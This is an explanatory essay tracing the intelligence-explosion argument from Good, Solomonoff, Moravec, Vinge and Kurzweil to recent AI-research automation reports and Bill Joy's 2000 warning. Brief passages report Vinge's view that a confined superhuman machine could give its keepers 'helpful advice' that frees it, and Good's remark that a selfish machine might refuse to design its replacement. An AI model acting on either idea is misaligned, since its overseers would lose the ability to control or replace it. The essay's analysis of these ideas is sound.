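# Runaway technological acceleration by machine researchers: Bill Joy's warning and the case for and against

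## What is the claim about machines and runaway technology?

Runaway technological acceleration is the idea that machines able to do scientific research would speed it up, leading to better machines that would speed it up again. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion"; later writers often call it a technological singularity. For most of its history the idea concerned machines that nobody had built, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them, and that the leading companies aim to automate AI research itself.

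In April 2000, the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned that intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms) could lead to human extinction, and proposed that people stop developing the most dangerous of these technologies.

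### Why the pace depends on researchers

Technology advances when people find better ways to do things and others put them to use. People find these better ways through research, in which they make guesses, test them, discard most of them and build on the rest. The pace of technology therefore depends a good deal on how many people are doing research, how fast they work and how well they guess.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) start from the relation, shared by many economic models, that long-run growth equals the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. One of their examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of components on a computer chip. When they wrote, achieving that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth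 as much as one had then. Chips kept improving because the number of researchers grew so much.

Adding more researchers helps only up to a point. Twenty researchers can test twenty ideas side by side, but they also duplicate one another's work, and some problems have to be solved one step at a time. A researcher who thinks ten times faster gets through those steps sooner, at least where the experiments themselves don't take long. Skill is harder to quantify, but Chan and colleagues remark that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

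They also suggest considering the reverse case. If there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, progress would probably slow dramatically. It doesn't necessarily follow that ten times as many researchers would speed it up dramatically, because they would duplicate more work and face harder ideas. Still, the reverse case is a fair reason to think that a large change in the research workforce would affect the pace of progress.

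### Augmenting scientists and supplanting them

A machine augments scientists when it helps them get more done, and replaces them when the research goes on without them. A telescope augments an astronomer, and so does a program that writes code at the astronomer's request.

In practice there is no sharp boundary between the two. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides AI research into engineers' tasks and scientists' tasks. Engineers write the code for an experiment, watch for crashes, and find and fix bugs. Scientists propose hypotheses, design the experiments and decide which ideas should get scarce computing time. At the time of the workshop, AI systems helped most with engineering, especially coding.

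Hours of machine work are a poor guide to whether AI is augmenting human researchers or supplanting them. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of running time by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps) for every human workday in its research organisation. But Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, point out that OpenAI's report also stressed that human steering was still important, which makes this augmentation on a large scale. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that comes closer to supplanting. In March 2026, AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development work on their own, with people overseeing them only in broad terms, and by August they did 26%.

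The distinction matters because a human step limits the speed-up. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, nine for coding and experiments and one for a scientist to decide what to try next. If machines cut the nine weeks to nothing, the project becomes ten times faster, but improving the machines further won't speed it up while the scientist still needs that week.

Once machines also make the decisions, that limit disappears, and the size of the research workforce depends on how many computers there are and how efficiently the programs use them. Chan and colleagues estimate how large it might be. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and in one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing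 for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate rests on the large assumption that AI systems will reach the level of expert researchers at about today's running costs.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company's AI systems do research on AI. They propose a change to the way a model computes its answers, write the code, test it on a small model and find that it halves the computing needed for each answer. Once the company adopts the change, the same computers can run twice as many copies of the improved model, and these start looking for the next improvement. This is one turn of the research feedback loop, in which machines do research that yields better machines, which then do more or better research. The machines could also become smarter and faster, so each generation could be what Chan and colleagues call a "larger, smarter, and faster" workforce.

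This kind of feedback has long existed in chip design, where better chips run better design tools. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may differ in how much of the next generation of systems the current one would produce. Chip design tools speed up one part of a job that people do. As AI systems take over more of the tasks in AI research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work.

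Loops also differ in how long one full cycle takes, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the generation time. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model and feeds it its tasks can take seconds, improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. Much of the current discussion concerns software as a whole because a company can use better software in its own research almost at once, while better hardware must first be manufactured.

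Three terms recur in this literature. AI research automation means handing the work of building AI systems over to AI systems. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved ones take part in the next round. An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues use the term, is a speed-up so large that years of advances happen in months or less. The terms are not interchangeable, since Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" even to cases where people still do nearly all the work, and to cases where the gains soon taper off.

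### Four shapes of growth

"Acceleration" can mean several patterns. The table shows an imaginary measure of machine capability that starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years under each pattern.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 3.9 | 2.95 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 40 |
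| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 64 | – |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | – |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor over each equal period, here doubling every two years. The percentage rate of exponential growth is therefore constant, though people often use "exponential" for anything very fast. A research feedback loop that only kept growth exponential would not count as runaway.

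In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. The measure in the table doubles in the first two years, quadruples in the next two and grows eightfold in the two after that. It becomes enormous but remains finite on every date.

In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. Ord takes this example from a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined digital researchers that double the speed of computers and thereby double their own speed. Two years plus one plus a half and so on adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. A mathematical model has a finite-time singularity when some quantity in it reaches infinity at a definite date, as happens here.

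After three years the four measures still lie between 2.5 and 4, and real measurements of AI progress are too rough to show a gap of that size clearly. Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo ratings are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength, and Ord notes that the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

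### Does anyone expect infinity?

Hardly anyone expects technology to grow "without bound" in reality. Such growth occurs in models, and Ord writes that he is not sure whether anyone working in the field believes it will actually happen. Chan and colleagues, whose own equations contain a singularity, call the result impossible in reality because people or machines must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can operate only so fast. Even Ray Kurzweil, the inventor many readers associate with the singularity, doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world."

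Li and colleagues cite a precedent from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a singular curve, one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to two thousand years of world population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed with the population still finite.

A model that fails at its end point can still describe the years before it well. Ord compares singular growth with ordinary exponential growth, which often fits the early part of a process that later levels off in an S-shaped curve. If research by machines followed a singular curve for a while and then flattened out, the important thing would be how advanced it had become by then. The danger doesn't depend on singular growth, either. Ord points out that if machines made AI research ten times faster, without changing the shape of its progress, the world would get a decade of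 advances every year.

### Three claims in one argument

With infinity out of the way, the argument comes apart into three claims that people often assert or deny together:

- Machines can do research, including the parts that now call for a scientist's judgement.
- Their research feeds back strongly enough that progress keeps getting faster.
- The acceleration goes very far before something stops it.

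Each claim can be false even if the one before it is true. A company might hand all its research to machines, but if new ideas became harder to find exactly as fast as the machine workforce grew, progress would continue at a constant percentage rate. Or progress might accelerate for a year and then run into the limits of existing chips or training data.

Toner and colleagues found that people at their workshop talked past each other because they pictured this process differently. In the "explosion" picture, all three claims hold, and research goes ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times faster than people could manage alone. In the "fizzle" picture, machines do more and more of the research, but its results are too small to compound, and capabilities level off early. Two other pictures reject the claim that machines will do the whole job. In one, a few tasks resist automation and hold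 back everything else. In the other, people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution that machines cannot yet make, so AI research may move very fast with people still central to it.

The workshop reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question in advance, because one observer may see a task that machines do badly as a lasting obstacle while another sees it as the next big gain. Their doubt seems justified about the feedback and how far it goes. It is less justified about whether machines can do research, since anyone with access to the laboratories can check that task by task.

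### Two meanings of "inevitable"

Writers on this subject often call the acceleration inevitable, and they may mean either of two things. One is that machines will cause acceleration once they do research. Good meant this when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion if a machine far beyond any human intellect existed. His sentence leaves open whether anyone has to build the machine.

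The other meaning is that society cannot stop the acceleration, even if it wants to, because any company or country that held back would fall behind its rivals. Toner and colleagues, for example, expect competition to drive AI developers to automate their work as fast as they can, even if the developers dislike some of the effects.

Neither claim implies the other. Someone could be certain that machine researchers would set off an explosion and that governments could forbid them, or think that nothing will stop companies from automating research but expect only a modest speed-up. Joy thought the technological danger was real and near, and wrote that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes." He did not believe it was already too late to change course, "but we aren't trying yet."

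## Who first made the argument, and how did each version work?

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, came close to the argument in 1951, when he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers." Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good in 1959. Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

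### The last invention

Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how people might bring this about. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With many times the money, people could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby, and with slightly more, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science." He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

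Good also saw ways the process could stall. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it enlarge itself instead. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, in which case machines would translate, write poetry and search vast stores of information at great speed, but without inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

The famous version is Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under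 control."

Many later writers leave that condition out. In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the argument, Chalmers (2010) ends the quotation just before it. The condition makes Good's claim much weaker, since people could stop inventing only if the machine told them how to control it. Even so, his article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

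In Chalmers's version, a machine more intelligent than any human would be better than humans at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than any that humans could design. If humans designed the first machine, it could therefore design a successor more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to that successor. He adds that the machines must also use these abilities, which a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop them from doing.

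The chain yields better and better machines, but it doesn't determine how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If the first machine beat its designers by 10 points on some scale, the second beat the first by 5, and the gains kept halving, every machine would be better than the last, but the total gain would never exceed 20 points.

### Ten thousand artificial scientists

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, estimated when the process would happen and how fast. He imagined machines with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and asked what would happen once people could afford ten thousand of them, which he assumed would match the world's creative computer scientists. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he reasoned that doubling the workforce with machines would make it halve every two.

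He expressed this in two equations, where *c* is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and *x* is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is yearly spending on artificial researchers, and *A* is a constant set so that a community of size 1 doubles *x* every four years.

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In words, the community grows as fast as the money buys machines, and the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Combining the two gives

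dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Growth is roughly proportional to the square of the community's size, so a community twice as large grows about four times as fast. For any positive spending, *c* reaches infinity at a definite date.

Solomonoff then put numbers into the equations. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 in 2025, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 million. If $10 million a year were spent from then on, the equations would reach infinity about 11 years later, in 2036. With ten times the spending, this would take 4.6 years, and with a tenth of it, 21.5 years.

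He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" but thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. To show what that would mean, he asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

Solomonoff's hundredfold growth looks less secure than he made it sound once his equation is worked through. The community has not quite doubled after five years and is roughly ten times its original size after ten. It passes a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the point where the equation goes to infinity, and Solomonoff warned that equations of this kind usually break down near such a point. He thought the weak spot was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. So far that had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes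 to integrated circuits. He could foresee several more, but beyond those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past."

### Two years, one year, six months

People usually tell this story in a simpler form, with doublings that take two years, then one year, then six months. Chalmers credits the underlying argument to Solomonoff's 1985 paper, but the series does not appear there. He quotes it from a 1996 web article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In Solomonoff's version, the research community grows because people buy more machines, while in Yudkowsky's the number of researchers stays the same and they think faster.

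Suppose that researchers working at human speed need two years to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are programs running on those computers. Every doubling then halves the calendar time they need for the next two years' worth of thinking:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

The sum never passes four because each doubling uses up only half of the time that remains before the end of the fourth year.

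The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes, among other things, that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each took twice as much thought as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, and every doubling would take two years. The history of chips falls between these cases. Bloom and colleagues found an eighteenfold rise in research effort, which, spread over some twenty doublings, is about 15% more effort each time. If a faster researcher is as good as several slower ones, each doubling would then take about 58% as long as the one before, and the infinity would still come, but after 4.7 years instead of 4.

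The series also leaves out capital, including the time and money needed to build factories and produce the new chips. If manufacturing added three months to each round, the doublings would take 27 months, 15, 9, 6 and so on, approaching three months but never falling below it. Infinitely many doublings would then take forever. Growth would settle into an ordinary exponential, though a very fast one, with computing speed doubling almost four times a year.

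Chalmers accepts that relativity, quantum mechanics or a finite supply of energy would eventually stop the doublings. But he doubts that human brains are anywhere near that limit, so he thinks machines might still go far beyond human capacity in a fairly short time. Yudkowsky's page is now labeled "obsolete," and in later work he did not endorse the argument from hardware trends.

### Automated engineers

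K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is best known for introducing nanotechnology to the public, but it also has a chapter on thinking machines. Drexler, an engineer, distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with people. Only technical AI mattered for his argument, because a system could design engines or computers without being able to hold a conversation or pass for a human.

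His main example of a program that already invented things was Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had used to design an unusual fleet that won a war game. Solomonoff had been more guarded about Eurisko a year earlier. He said it did well in several fields, but Lenat had not managed to get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

Drexler expected automated engineers to design better computers and better automated engineers. Because their hardware would be far faster than nerve cells, they might work a million times faster than people. Assemblers, devices that build products atom by atom, would remove most of the delay in manufacturing their designs, although at the time assemblers had only been proposed. Engineering also suits the argument better than science does, because designers can often calculate from known physical laws instead of waiting for experiments.

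In Drexler's version, technology would advance very quickly, field by field, until it reached the limits set by natural law, and then level off.

### Minds greater than human

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did more than anyone else to attach the word "singularity" to these ideas. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) traced the word to a conversation in which the computing pioneer John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. He himself considered the arrival of greater-than-human minds essential to the singularity, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

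Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network and its users might in effect "wake up." Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Most of these routes augment people rather than replace them. He thought augmentation was probably easier, since people could build on minds that already worked.

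He argues by analogy that progress will speed up. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tries things out in the real world. People can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from people as people differ from animals, and they could create even more intelligent minds in even less time. The analogy gives a reason to expect a large change but doesn't establish how fast it would happen, and it rests on a single earlier case.

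Vinge also doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The same doubt applies to the series of shrinking doublings, in which the researchers become faster but never better. If a later doubling required an idea beyond them, thinking faster would not help.

His essay gives no end point for the runaway. He claims that forecasts stop working at a certain point, which could be true even if growth levelled off soon afterwards. He said he would be shown wrong if hardware improvements began to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would then have very powerful computers but no way to improve them further. People would probably see this as "a golden age," and it would also be "an end of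 progress."

Good's condition about docility is also relevant to a disagreement between Drexler and Vinge. Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines with physical barriers or strict rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge answered that a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He also did not expect governments to prevent such machines, because each advance in automation gave its owner too great an advantage over rivals.

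### How little feedback it takes

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put Vinge's idea into equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He used *W* for the world's knowledge and *V* for the speed of computers, and first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = exp(W). For instance, if a better sorting method halves the work and a better circuit doubles the number of components in the same space, together they make the computer four times as fast.

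When people working at a steady pace produce all the knowledge, *W* rises in a straight line and *V* rises exponentially, which is the ordinary Moore's law. When computers produce it, at a rate proportional to their speed, *V* reaches infinity at a finite date. In the case Moravec called most realistic, people carry on at their steady pace while computers gradually overtake them:

dW/dt = 1 + V

This curve also ends in a singularity. But for a long time it looks just like the curve for people working alone, so a smooth Moore's law in the early years is not evidence against a later runaway.

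Moravec thought his starting assumption "surely too optimistic," because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger store of knowledge takes more computing to search. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power, expecting the singularity to disappear, and was surprised that it persisted even when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge. Computing power could grow that way if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge. When total computing power grew only in proportion to knowledge, progress slowed to exponential growth.

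Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its current size raised to some power. The quantity reaches a singularity if and only if the power is above 1, and the closer the power is to 1, the later the singularity comes. The table shows the effect of different powers on a quantity whose first doubling takes two years.

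| Power | Each doubling takes | Infinity comes after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | half as long as the last | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 29% less time than the last | 7 years |
| 1.1 | 7% less time than the last | 30 years |
| 1.01 | 0.7% less time than the last | 290 years |
| 1 | the same time as the last | never |

The top row is the series from Yudkowsky's article. The other rows show that the total time is still finite with much smaller speed-ups, as long as each doubling is shorter than the last by the same percentage. They also show that a singularity in the equations may be too remote to matter. If one were due in 290 years, something the equations leave out would change the curve long before then.

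Ord notes that Solomonoff and Moravec modelled machine labour feeding back into computing progress long before economists built similar models. In *Re: Hans Moravec*, a 1999 post in a mailing-list discussion of Moravec's page, Hal Finney objected that knowledge would probably not keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and it would get harder to coordinate so many computers and people. His objection doesn't challenge Moravec's mathematics, but it casts doubt on whether the exponent stays above 1 in reality, which can't be settled mathematically.

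### An acceleration already under way

In Ray Kurzweil's version, the acceleration began long before machines could do research. In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls spending part of the 1990s gathering data on information technologies and developing a theory he named the law of accelerating returns. The theory underlies his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) states it in full. It holds that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. By this account, the acceleration began with the first cells. Computers contributed to it well before they could do research, and Kurzweil wrote in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that they were already working out many details of the next generation's design.

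Kurzweil knew that no single technology improves forever. Each follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. He argued that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens. Computing had passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors before it reached integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

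He plotted the computing speed that a thousand dollars bought, for 49 machines across the twentieth century, and found that it grew faster than exponentially. Speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote. He called this a double exponential, meaning exponential growth whose rate also grows exponentially.

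Kurzweil's equations produce double-exponential growth in two steps. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. People also spend exponentially more on computing as it becomes more useful, which adds the second exponential. The extra acceleration in Kurzweil's model therefore comes from rising spending, whereas in Moravec's it comes from the machines' own work.

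A double exponential can look a lot like a singularity. Suppose each doubling takes two years divided by its place in the series, so that the first four take two years, one year, eight months and six months. The times shrink too slowly for their sum to stay finite, so growth never reaches infinity. But the tenth doubling is complete within six years and the thousandth within fifteen, so machines that improved at this rate would still be worrying.

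The curve Kurzweil actually fitted is far gentler. In his formula, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000, and would reach about four months in 2100. His best-known forecast, that the twenty-first century would see some twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of 2000, instead assumes that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He gets twenty thousand by counting each decade at the rate reached at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer fifteen thousand years.

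*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, includes equations that lead to a mathematical singularity, where growth becomes infinite. Kurzweil set them aside because matter and energy are apparently finite and because the trends to date matched a double exponential. He used "the Singularity" to mean the nearly vertical part of a curve that always stays finite, and he did not expect the limits of matter and energy to constrain growth for a couple of centuries. Yet he called his assumption that computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge conservative, since innovations usually multiply one another's effects. Had he included that multiplication in his equations, he would have arrived at Moravec's singularity, so his finite curve depends heavily on his data.

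### Six arguments with one name

| Version | What the machines do | What speeds up | What would end or prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Design better machines than people can | The intelligence of each new machine | A ceiling on machine intelligence, if one exists |
| Solomonoff | Add to the number of computer scientists | The fall in the cost of computing | A lack of new hardware technologies |
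| Drexler | Do engineering design | Technology in general | The limits of natural law |
| Vinge | Think beyond human ability, alone or joined to people | All progress, past the point of prediction | Chip design too complex to automate |
| Moravec | Produce knowledge about computing | Computer speed | Feedback too weak to beat an exponential |
| Kurzweil | Supply better tools, and later the researchers | Technological change as a whole | The limits of matter and energy |

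Evidence for or against one of these arguments may not apply to the others. If computing stopped getting cheaper, Solomonoff's version would fail and Kurzweil's would be seriously weakened, but Good's could survive, because a machine might still design a better program to run on the same chips. Similarly, a century of falling computing costs is good evidence for Kurzweil's trend but little evidence that a machine could design one better than itself.

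Vinge's and Kurzweil's versions also differ on how much warning people would get. Vinge thought the decisive event would probably come unexpectedly, perhaps even to the researchers involved, and that the human era might end within a month or two, or even a day or two. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he listed Kurzweil's version as a "soft takeoff," a transition that takes years, and people might still argue afterwards about when it began and ended.

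## What did Bill Joy fear?

Bill Joy heard about accelerating technology from Kurzweil in person. In the autumn of 1998 both men spoke at Telecosm, a technology conference. Mind Matters' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021), an article by the moderator of Kurzweil's panel, places the conference at Lake Tahoe. Afterwards Joy was in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness, when Kurzweil came across them. As Joy tells it, Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle replied that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious.

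Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, an inventor he respected, told him they might arrive soon. He gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and after reading it Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

Searle's objection has no bearing on how fast machines could do research. In his best-known argument, the Chinese Room, a person carries on an intelligent conversation by following rules, without understanding a word of it. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, describes this as a story about a machine that shows understanding without having any. The argument therefore assumes that a machine can behave intelligently, and research needs only the behaviour. If a machine designed a chip that ran twice as fast, the chip's speed would not depend on whether the machine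 had any experience of designing it.

Consciousness matters much more to Kurzweil's promise that people could live on as machines, since a copy with no inner life would be a poor form of survival. Joy also doubted that promise, because he thought a robot's existence would not be like a human one in any sense people understand.

### A change of mind about chips

Joy, who had helped design three families of microprocessors, had thought Moore's law might last only until about 2010, when chips would start to reach physical limits. Physicists had also convinced him that nanotechnology might never work, or at least not soon. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as the parts of a circuit, had become practical. After that, Joy expected Moore's law to hold for another thirty years, and thought the breakthrough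 to Drexler's assemblers would quite likely come within twenty.

Joy wrote that by 2030 people would probably be able to mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Castillo gives the doubling time behind this figure as 18 months in *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*, a report on a speech Joy gave at Harvard. Thirty years contain twenty such doublings, which multiply the starting figure by 1,048,576. If each doubling took two years, power would increase by a factor of about 33,000.

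Joy forecast ordinary exponential growth, without runaway acceleration. Kurzweil expected faster growth. In *The 21st Century*, the text of a talk from November 2000, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that computing power was then doubling perhaps every 11 months. Even if that pace never quickened, computing power would multiply about seven billion times in thirty years.

Neither figure shows how a powerful computer would become an intelligent one. Joy wrote that in all his years of working on software and chips, he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because software was so fragile and plainly unable to think. In *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, a talk given in October 1999, Joy (2000) said that machines might well surpass human intelligence "within the next century." Six months later, his essay said that an intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030. It based that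 date on computing power and didn't explain who would write the programs, or how.

### The argument in seven steps

The essay mixes memoir, quotation and warning, and Joy never sets out its main argument in order. It runs roughly like this:

1. By 2030, computers will be about a million times as powerful as in 2000.
2. With that power and with advances in physics and genetics, people will be able to design new organisms, build devices atom by atom and make intelligent robots.
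3. All of these can copy themselves, so one release could do damage far beyond its original scale.
4. Making them will take knowledge but no rare materials or large facilities, so small groups and even individuals will be able to do it.
5. Companies will develop the technologies quickly because they are so profitable, and nobody can take the knowledge back once it is out.
6. Defences will come too late, or will be as dangerous as the things they are meant to stop.
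7. So unless people give up the most dangerous of these technologies, someone may well cause a catastrophe, by malice or by accident, that could end the human species.

The conclusion depends on the sixth step, because a world with many attackers and good defences might suffer often without ever coming close to extinction. Joy spends only a few paragraphs on defences, and much of his case against them is an analogy with the failed plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles.

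Joy gives no probability of his own, but he cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through." Neither man based his estimate on Joy's argument. Markoff (2000), covering the essay's publication, asked Joy whether a technological species could expect to survive. Joy answered yes, "but not without additional care."

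### How the new technologies differ from the old weapons

Joy's abbreviation GNR stands for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He contrasts these with NBC, the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century.

| | NBC weapons | GNR technologies |
|---|---|---|
| What they require | Rare materials, secret knowledge or large facilities | Knowledge and a computer |
| Who develops them | Mostly governments and their armed forces | Almost entirely companies |
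| Who could misuse them | Mostly states | Also small groups and individuals |
| What one release does | Harm limited by the size of the weapon | Harm that grows as the thing copies itself |

Self-replication worried Joy most. A bomb explodes once, but a device that copied itself every hour would become about a trillion devices after 40 hours if it found enough material. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he compares self-replication to flu, which takes over part of the body to make more of itself and then passes to the next person. Drexler had described an extreme case in which tough artificial bacteria outcompete real ones and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo" problem.

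Joy told Walker that destructive technologies had not had this character before. That is true of bombs and nerve gas, but a weapon made from smallpox would also spread by itself. Joy's own example of a genetic disaster, from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, is also a biological weapon, which a molecular biologist builds after his family is murdered. So what is new in genetics is how many people could make such a weapon.

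Joy called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction," or KMD. He expected biology to become a matter of computing, so that the barriers facing a newcomer would eventually disappear. In *Gare aux robots cinglés* ("Beware of crazy robots"), an article for the French newspaper *Libération*, Joy (2000) predicted that within fifty years these technologies would be as easy to use as a laser printer. But he admitted to Walker that genetic engineers still needed laboratory experiments. Someone with the design for a virus has to make it, test it and keep it alive, so knowledge alone would be enough only if machines took over that work.

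Commercial development made the problem harder. Companies wanted GNR for medicines, crops and faster chips, and Joy saw no profit for anyone in publicising the dangers. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), an interview published soon after the essay, he listed seven reasons GNR would be harder to regulate than nuclear technology. Besides self-replication, commercial value and cheap access, he named the speed of progress, the impossibility of recalling something once released, the blurring of the line between machines and living things, and the difficulty of foreseeing results.

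He was less consistent about whom to fear. He told Salon that commercial companies didn't worry him and that he wanted to keep the tools away from "crazy people." In the same year he told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture ending in a disaster nobody had foreseen. The two fears call for different precautions, since keeping dangerous tools away from individuals would not prevent a company's accident.

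### Outcompeted by robots

Joy feared that robots could end humanity even if no one misused them. Once an intelligent robot existed, he thought, it would be "only a small step" to a robot species, one that could make evolved copies of itself. The step looks larger than that, because robots that copied themselves would need metals, chips and power, and would have to run much of an industrial economy to get them, unless molecular assemblers made the factories unnecessary.

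Joy turned to Moravec's book *Robot* for what might follow. It compares people to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge rose at Panama, mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems arrived from the north and displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected something similar in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up their prices until people couldn't afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people, but he expected robots to succeed humanity eventually.

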